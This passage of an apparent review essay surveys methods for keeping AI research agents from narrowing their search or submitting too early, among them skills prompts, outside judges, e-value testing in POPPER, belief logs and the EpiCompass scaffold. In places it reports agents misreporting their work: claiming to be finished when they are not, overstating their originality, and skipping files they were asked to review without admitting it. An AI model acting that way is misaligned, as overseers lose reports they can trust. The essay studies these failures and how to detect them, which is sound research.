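An early success can narrow a search as much as an early conclusion can. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the scores. Each run had eight processors and 12 hours, and the agents could not see the test data.

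The agents usually began with varied ideas, but once something worked, they tended to stop looking for other approaches and make small adjustments to that one. For example, an agent might find in the first hour that a certain activation function (a basic component of a neural network) helped, then spend the remaining time trying different random seeds and learning rates. The agents also misjudged their own originality. Claude repeatedly described a standard way of scheduling the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

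The researchers wrote three sets of instructions, called skills, to counter these habits:

- The ideation skill has the agent search the literature first and take on the role of a "crazy research scientist" who despises parameter tuning. The agent then plans ambitious experiments as well as safe ones.
- The experiment-management skill tells the agent to monitor its jobs, keep the processors busy, speed up its code and give priority to ambitious experiments.
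- An hourly checklist asks whether the agent is designing creative experiments or only adjusting parameters.

With all three skills, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. The average improvement for Codex, running GPT-5.4, rose from 4.4% to 8.1%, and it did better on 12. Three benchmarks account for Codex's whole gain, because its changes on the other 17 nearly cancel out.

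The clearest example of a new idea came from a benchmark on predicting the flow of electricity through a power grid. Without the skills, Opus added the benchmark's error measure to the existing training method and adjusted some settings, which cut the error by 64%. With them, it made this error the main training target, since the error can be calculated from the laws of physics without labelled examples. It also used the model's prediction as a starting point for solving the physical equations, and cut the error by 91%. But on the same benchmark, Codex achieved a 4.6% improvement without the skills and a 12.8% decline with them.

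Because the main comparison added all three skills together, it can't show how much of the effect came from wider search. Only the checklist is aimed solely at keeping the agent from drifting back to small adjustments. The literature search gives the agent more information, and better management of experiments lets it do more useful computation in the same 12 hours.

### Testing the scientific method itself

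*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) started with a system that made a language model follow the steps of the scientific method. The task was to write a program that finds motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In each round, a Scientist agent stated a hypothesis, predicted a score, wrote code, tested it and compared the result with its prediction.

When progress stalled, a second agent, named after the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, tried a fresh approach without seeing the history of past experiments. Its prompt contained a randomly chosen challenge to a common assumption, along with an idea from another field, such as how architects design buildings to survive the failure of one part.

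The system seemed to work. A program's score is the probability that it ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy. The system's best program averaged 0.842 on 132 datasets, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. It also ran 11 times faster than STREME.

Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the system's success. Before starting, he registered his hypotheses and main measure, and predicted that removing parts of the method would not improve the results. Each version of the system had ten runs of 15 scored attempts each. All versions used the same model, GLM-4.7, and a smaller benchmark with 15 proteins.

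For comparison, Smith collected about 200 independent attempts, each by a new agent that made one try and stopped. He used these to calculate the expected best score of 15 such attempts. This baseline matters because any process that makes 15 attempts and keeps the best will appear to make progress. The table compares the baseline with nine of the ten versions.

| Version | Average best score after 15 attempts |
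|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, scoring method, starting program and last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full method without comparing predictions with results | 0.854 |
| Full method without notes on causes | 0.849 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| No scientific-method steps | 0.846 |
| Full method without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full method with only an overall score as feedback | 0.832 |
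| No scientific-method steps and only an overall score as feedback | 0.811 |
| Full method with an enforced worksheet | 0.807 |
| Full method | 0.794 |

The full method did worse than independent attempts and used about seven times as many tokens. Only the minimal prompt clearly beat both sets of independent attempts that Smith collected. In the versions that required agents to make predictions, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time. When it fell outside, it was usually below the range, and the predictions did not improve during a run.

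It is less certain that the full method did worse than that it did not help. Smith had registered tests only for the full method doing better, so he reports the worse performance as exploratory. With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more between two versions, which is enough to separate the minimal prompt from the full method but not to rank most of the individual steps.

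The minimal prompt's advantage also disappeared on a separate, larger benchmark of 53 proteins. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, the minimal prompt's best scored 0.874, and the best independent attempt scored 0.876. Some programs had become too specialised for the small benchmark. In one run without the scientific-method steps, the score on the larger benchmark rose to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the small one.

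The experiment provides little evidence about whether a new framing helps. Smith reports that the Kuhn agent was no more useful than a simple instruction, but none of the ten versions removes only that agent.

Smith concludes that language-model agents sample and recombine what they learned in training, and do not reason their way to new knowledge. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one model and one task. The task also rewarded a high score, and an agent could improve a motif-finding program by trial and error without understanding why it works. Making predictions and comparing them with results is meant to show whether an explanation is true, so these steps might matter more in a DiscoverPhysics world, where the agent has to explain the law.

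### Separating wider search from computation and tools

Smith's comparison with independent attempts would be useful for the other methods too, because it shows whether a method does more than give the model extra chances. In a related comparison, Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested one search agent against four working in parallel. The four agents found good solutions sooner, but with the same total spending they did no better than one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline.

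AgentDiscover as a whole did better than rival systems that used the same model and spent the same amount. On a task to speed up a program, for example, it got the program down to 960 processor cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best rival. The database, the agent's own tools and the resets may all have contributed to that lead, which extra computation does not explain.

The best evidence that wider search itself helps comes from the AutoDiscovery follow-up, where choosing less predictable and less familiar hypotheses helped even after the system had removed duplicates. AgentDiscover's resets provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The minimal prompt in Smith's study, which gave the agent only its last attempt, also suggests that a long history can hinder the agent. Explore-then-commit included a better tool, the power-law fit, and much of its improvement in accuracy could have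 come from that tool rather than from wider search.

An agent with a wider search may also answer before using its full budget. In explore-then-commit, the model could end exploration at any time by submitting a draft. It could choose up to 32 measurements after the opening ones, but chose about five on average. In the runs with an interpreter on medium laws, the final law was wrong 58% of the time. These agents used some rounds for calculations instead of measurements, but many probably still stopped too soon.

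## Trials of checks made before a result is submitted

An agent that searches more widely can still submit at any time. Developers have tried to fix this by taking the decision of when to submit away from the agent, or by requiring it to pass a check before its answer counts.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with up to 12 hours for each. Most models often ended their runs early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they could not solve. A second scaffold kept agents from ending their runs early and prompted them to work in small steps. With it, the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and that of o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

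Claude was the only model that had not often stopped early, so it had the least to gain, and the new prompts may have hurt it. Starace and colleagues suspected that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had blocked early endings without changing the prompts, but they did not test this. Even with 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached only 26.0%. These models are now old. An agent reproducing a published paper also already knows which result it is aiming for, so the experiment is better evidence about wasted time than about how well agents judge when a question is settled.

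Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, put the decision about whether to stop in a separate program that runs the agent and checks for signs that it has finished. The program sends a summary of the evidence to another language model, which acts as a judge. The program can then do nothing, send a correction, or restart the agent with instructions to continue. The agent's task was to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns.

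They had first tried a simpler fix, adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined ideas sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass. Because that paragraph was meant to improve the agent's ideas, not to keep it working, a different prompt might have prevented the early stop.

In one run with the outside program, the judge rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. None was good enough, so the run ended with the original fire model, but the extra tests gave the negative result better support. In another run, the judge kept the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the original's.

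The judge also overruled the agent's score by choosing the lower-scoring of two candidates whose global scores were almost the same, 0.6774 and 0.6767. The higher-scoring candidate lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086, because it predicted too little fire in places that do burn, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as a single clear case, and only a few runs support the rest of their argument. They show that an outside program can reopen a run, but not how often doing so improves the answer.

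Making an agent continue helps only if it can find and fix its mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten agents doing command-line tasks checked a complete solution more than 99% of the time, yet many wrong solutions passed. When a check did expose an error, the agents repaired it in only 49% of cases. Agents can also misreport their checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs and usually did not admit it.

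### Adding up evidence with e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses accumulated test results instead of the agent's confidence to decide whether to accept a hypothesis. One agent designs a statistical test of a consequence of the hypothesis, and another runs it. The system converts each result into an e-value and accepts the hypothesis if the product of the e-values so far passes a threshold.

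An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect.

A gambler's winnings are a simple example. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. The gambler starts with £1 and always bets half of the current total on heads, at even odds. Heads multiplies the total by 1.5 and tails by 0.5, so with a fair coin the average multiplier is 1. After six heads in a row, the gambler has £11.39.

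If the coin is fair, the gambler can't end with £10 or more in over a tenth of games, because those games alone would bring the average above £1. In general, for any error rate α:

P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α

E is the e-value, and the probability is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true. A threshold of 10 limits the risk of a false positive to 10%, and a threshold of 20 limits it to 5%.

This limit still holds under optional stopping, which inflates the error of an ordinary significance test. A gambler might quit as soon as the total reaches £10. Each bet is fair regardless of earlier results, so no rule for quitting can raise the average final total above £1. At most a tenth of games can therefore reach £10, even if the gambler may play forever. Likewise, an agent can check its total after every test and stop as soon as it passes the threshold, and the limit still holds.

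POPPER's tests produce p-values, each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. When κ = ½, e = 1/(2√p), which averages 1 if p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The table shows a published example in which POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The p-values are from the paper, and the e-values are calculated assuming κ = ½, which fits the paper's totals.

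| What the agent tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether ZAP70 and the pathway's genes are active in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Whether variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Whether rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

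The third test produced no p-value, and the final total implies that the system counted it as a p-value of 1. The product passed the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

Because the method allows stopping at any time, it misses more real effects, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as a loss of power. With this formula and a 10% error rate, a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to pass the threshold alone, while an ordinary test needs only 0.1 or lower.

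### What the guarantee assumes

The limit on false positives holds under three conditions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the individual tests.
- Each test must give a valid p-value, and the agent must choose the test without having seen the data it will use.
- The decision to stop must depend only on results so far.

Huang and colleagues enforce the second condition partly by showing the design agent only the names of tables and columns. The first condition is harder to guarantee. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active in certain immune cells, so both may appear more active in tissue that contains many of those cells. The second test in the table could then show a strong correlation even if neither gene affected the other.

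In POPPER's relevance check, a language model rates how closely each test follows from the hypothesis and rejects those with low ratings. With a target false acceptance rate of 10%, POPPER accepted about 8% of false hypotheses on two sets of gene questions. Without the relevance check, it accepted 34% and 30%. With the check, it accepted 58% to 64% of true hypotheses across all the question sets. A standard method for combining p-values that does not account for optional stopping accepted 17% to 31% of false hypotheses.

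Those results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of false hypotheses on one set of gene questions, so the mathematics did not prevent errors when the model could not meet the conditions. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents can now calculate a p-value automatically, but deciding whether the test was appropriate is not automated.

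The error rates may also be too low. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which removes misleading correlations as well as real ones. On unshuffled data, a confounded test like the one on tissues could lead the system to accept false hypotheses more often.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which is the opposite of the hypothesis it is examining, whereas Karl Popper, the philosopher it is named after, argued that scientists should try to refute their own theories. All four ZAP70 tests were positive tests, in which the hypothesis predicted that the agent would find something. An unfavourable result lowers the total, and the worst verdict is that the hypothesis remains unvalidated. POPPER therefore helps against premature submission by setting a stricter standard for accepting a claim, but it does not make the agent look for cases where its favoured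 hypothesis would fail.

An agent that tries many hypotheses needs a further correction. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that e-values account for looking at the data many times but not for looking in many places. An agent that ran POPPER on 100 false hypotheses at a 10% error rate could make about ten false discoveries.

### The case for adversarial experiments

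In the ICLR 2026 position paper *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that every claim an agent makes from existing data should come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. Researchers have always known they should do this, but it took time they could spend on another paper. If an agent can produce an analysis in almost no time, it can produce the best attempt at refuting it just as quickly, so there is less excuse for leaving that attempt out.

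Fa and Culjak argue that an agent writing a program can eliminate wrong versions by running them, whereas an agent reanalysing a fixed dataset can add another plausible explanation with each new choice of method, without eliminating any. In their view, only a new experiment that distinguishes between the explanations can eliminate some of them. They praise POPPER but therefore object that its "experiments" are analyses of existing databases.

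In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second found almost no association, with a p-value of 0.855.

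The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first agent's. In the same units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Treating the second result as evidence of no relationship would therefore mean abandoning the idea prematurely. The demonstration also shows only what agents can do when instructed to. It still supports the main argument, because a reader who saw only one of the reports could not tell how the agent had chosen its method.

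### Making the agent write down its beliefs

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a set of tools intended to make an agent's reasoning easier to check. The agent uses them to record hypotheses and how probable it thinks each one is. It can change a probability only by attaching evidence, and it must certify that any computation behind the evidence was sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. Nobody can delete an entry, so a reader can trace every change in the agent's views.

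The agents investigated why a simulation of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures. Some of them lowered the probability they gave an explanation after testing it. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after running tests. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which fell to 0.18.

For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran an agent that planned its work without the protocol. It spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The study's design partly explains the difference, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The study does not measure whether the protocol led to more correct conclusions.

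The thresholds are also weaker than they look, because the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, already above the threshold for support, and no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or an independent agent check the evidence. Weaker models made poorer use of the protocol. GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of them open.

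### EpiCompass: a tree of hypotheses and a last review

After classifying agents' errors, Yu and colleagues built EpiCompass, a scaffold in which a program does part of the checking. Each hypothesis has to be executable, so the program can calculate its predictions for every experiment so far. The program then labels each experiment as supporting the hypothesis, conflicting with it, or neutral.

The hypotheses form a tree. When one hypothesis grows out of another, the tree records which conflicts the new version resolves and which earlier results it no longer explains. The language model reads the labels and divides its belief among the hypotheses so that the probabilities add up to 1. The scaffold also lists what remains open:

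- experiments that no hypothesis explains
- inputs that the agent has never varied, or has tried at only two values
- pairs of hypotheses that no experiment has separated

When the agent is about to propose a hypothesis, EpiCompass generates four candidates. The model then picks one based on the new direction it opens and how well it fits the evidence. It is instructed to use only these criteria, not to choose the candidate it believes is true.

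The first time the agent submits, the scaffold shows it the whole tree and how many experiments it has left. The agent can then revise its answer, run more experiments or resubmit the same answer, and its second submission is final. Unlike the outside judge in the fire-model study, the scaffold never refuses a submission.

This review might not have stopped the enzyme agent from submitting its straight-line hypothesis. The line fit all four measurements, each taken at a different concentration, so the list of open questions would have been empty. If the tree had also contained a curve that flattens out, the list would have shown that no experiment distinguished the curve from the line. The review is therefore most useful when the agent has already thought of the correct alternative.

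Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with three baselines, giving every method the same limits on experiments. ReAct simply alternates between reasoning and action. Hypothesis Search generates four candidates and picks the most promising. The third baseline, adapted from POPPER, tests the agent's current hypothesis before submission and reports whether it passed. The table shows the percentage of correct laws on NewtonBench's altered physics and on 81 chemistry tasks that required finding the rate law of an enzyme reaction.

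| Model and task | ReAct | Hypothesis Search | POPPER's tests | EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, physics | 46.6 | 49.9 | 53.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, physics | 37.7 | 40.3 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B, physics | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chemistry | 64.2 | 61.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, chemistry | 87.7 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 90.1 |
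| Muse-Glimmer-30B, chemistry | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.9 | 85.2 |

EpiCompass was the most accurate in every row, although it beat ReAct with Gemini 3.7 Flash on chemistry by only two tasks out of 81. On DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of unfamiliar simulated worlds, it improved predictions far more than explanations. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the prediction error fell to a tenth of its ReAct level, while the average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Five of 33 runs passed on both measures, compared with two for ReAct, and the same number passed with POPPER's tests as with EpiCompass.

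### Which parts helped, and which errors remained

Yu and colleagues then removed the parts of EpiCompass one after another, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Version | Physics laws correct | Chemistry laws correct | Prediction error on DiscoverPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% | 1.42 |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% | 1.39 |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% | 4.32 |
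| Also without candidate selection | 47.8% | 64.2% | 25.46 |

The final review accounted for about three percentage points in physics and three tasks in chemistry. Belief updates mattered most in chemistry, and candidate selection in physics. The ablation removed parts cumulatively, so it doesn't measure what the review would achieve alone or what it adds when the beliefs are up to date.

EpiCompass improved how agents interpret evidence more than which evidence they look for. Across 243 NewtonBench runs, the share in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but did not revise its belief fell from 15.7% with ReAct to 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Narrow exploration fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, a difference of about five runs, which could easily be chance. The error count covered only physics, though, and narrow exploration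 had been the most common error in failed chemistry runs.

Agents did work somewhat longer. On DiscoverPhysics, the average run with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lengthened from 5.5 rounds to 7.7, out of 16 available rounds of experiments. The same model averaged only 1.5 rounds of proposing hypotheses on NewtonBench and 1.9 in chemistry, so many agents probably still submitted their first idea.

### A checker with the same blind spots

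Many of these methods use the same model as both agent and checker, so the checker may miss the same possibilities the agent missed. In EpiCompass, one model proposes the hypotheses, assigns the beliefs and reviews the answer. In the fire-model study, GPT-5.5 was both the researcher and the judge.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without knowing where they came from. For every model, the odds of accepting its own errors were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as the odds of accepting errors from other models. For example, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

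When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it made the same error, or one compatible with it, 79% of the time. Agreement between two attempts by the same model is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

A different kind of check worked better, even with the same model. The model first proposed a rival answer and identified a visible feature that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy then looked for that feature without knowing either answer, and the system kept the original answer only if the observation supported it. On average, this check accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method in which the model judged again without seeing the answer. It works like a small experiment designed to tell two hypotheses apart. However, the trial used small models looking at pictures, and a discovery agent may have to run a costly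 experiment to get a comparable observation.

Another remedy is to have a different model review the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors on average, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A smaller model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song could not verify some of the records for Claude. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment does not test whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes.

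### How a check can lower accuracy

POPPER's tests cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy in chemistry from 87.7% to 70.4%, a loss of 14 of the 81 tasks. Yu and colleagues do not explain the drop. One possible cause is that the tests rejected correct laws. Temperature and acidity shifted the measured reaction rates by about 5%, and the agent was supposed to leave these effects out of its law, so a test that required too close a match between predictions and measurements would reject a correct law. EpiCompass allowed for this shift by counting a match within 6% as support.

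A more general cause is that a check can't improve an answer that is already right, but can overturn it. An early version of the image check by Jin and colleagues caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that a model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, if 88 out of 100 answers were right, the check would catch about three errors and overturn about 11 correct answers. If both kinds of change matter equally, it would do more good than harm only when fewer than about two-thirds of the answers were right.

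The results for POPPER's tests fit this pattern. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 points in the three cases where ReAct scored below 65%, barely changed in the two where it scored between 66% and 70%, and fell by 17 points where it scored 88%. Six comparisons from one study are weak evidence, but they suggest that developers should measure how often a check rejects correct answers before requiring agents to follow it. A wrong rejection does less harm if the agent repeats the experiment than if it drops its hypothesis.

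### Can a scaffold repair the reasoning?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix these faults and developers will have to train models to reason better, partly because the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success. Yet EpiCompass raised accuracy on NewtonBench by 6 to 15 percentage points without changing the model.

The two findings are compatible, because the 1.5% figure comes from two generic scaffolds, neither of which enforced checks like those in EpiCompass.

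A scaffold's share of the variance is also a poor measure of how much it can help, because that share depends on how much the models and tasks differ. By a simple calculation, the model accounts for about 82% of the variance in the 12 NewtonBench scores in the table above, the scaffold for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for 2%. The scaffold's share is small because the three models differ so much, although the best scaffold produced a substantial gain with each of them. Adding an even weaker model would probably lower the scaffold's share further without making EpiCompass any less useful.

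Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found similar proportions among programming agents. Where the same models had run in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the combination of the two for 5%. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the scaffold's true share could be from 2% to 39%. On a second benchmark, the scaffold's share was 8%. A scaffold that helps one model may not help another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold and 38% to 39% in two others.

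The conclusion that scaffolds alone are not enough is better supported than the 1.5% figure. POPPER failed to control its errors with a weak model, and weaker models left hypotheses unresolved under the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Even with EpiCompass, agents failed to revise a belief in nearly a tenth of runs.

EpiCompass also had favourable conditions, because its program could replay every hypothesis against every measurement and, in chemistry, the agents knew which families of mechanism were possible. An agent studying personas in language models has no formula to replay and no list of possible mechanisms. The shadow evaluations gave agents questions of this kind, and both agents settled too early despite an exploration gate and repeated reviews.
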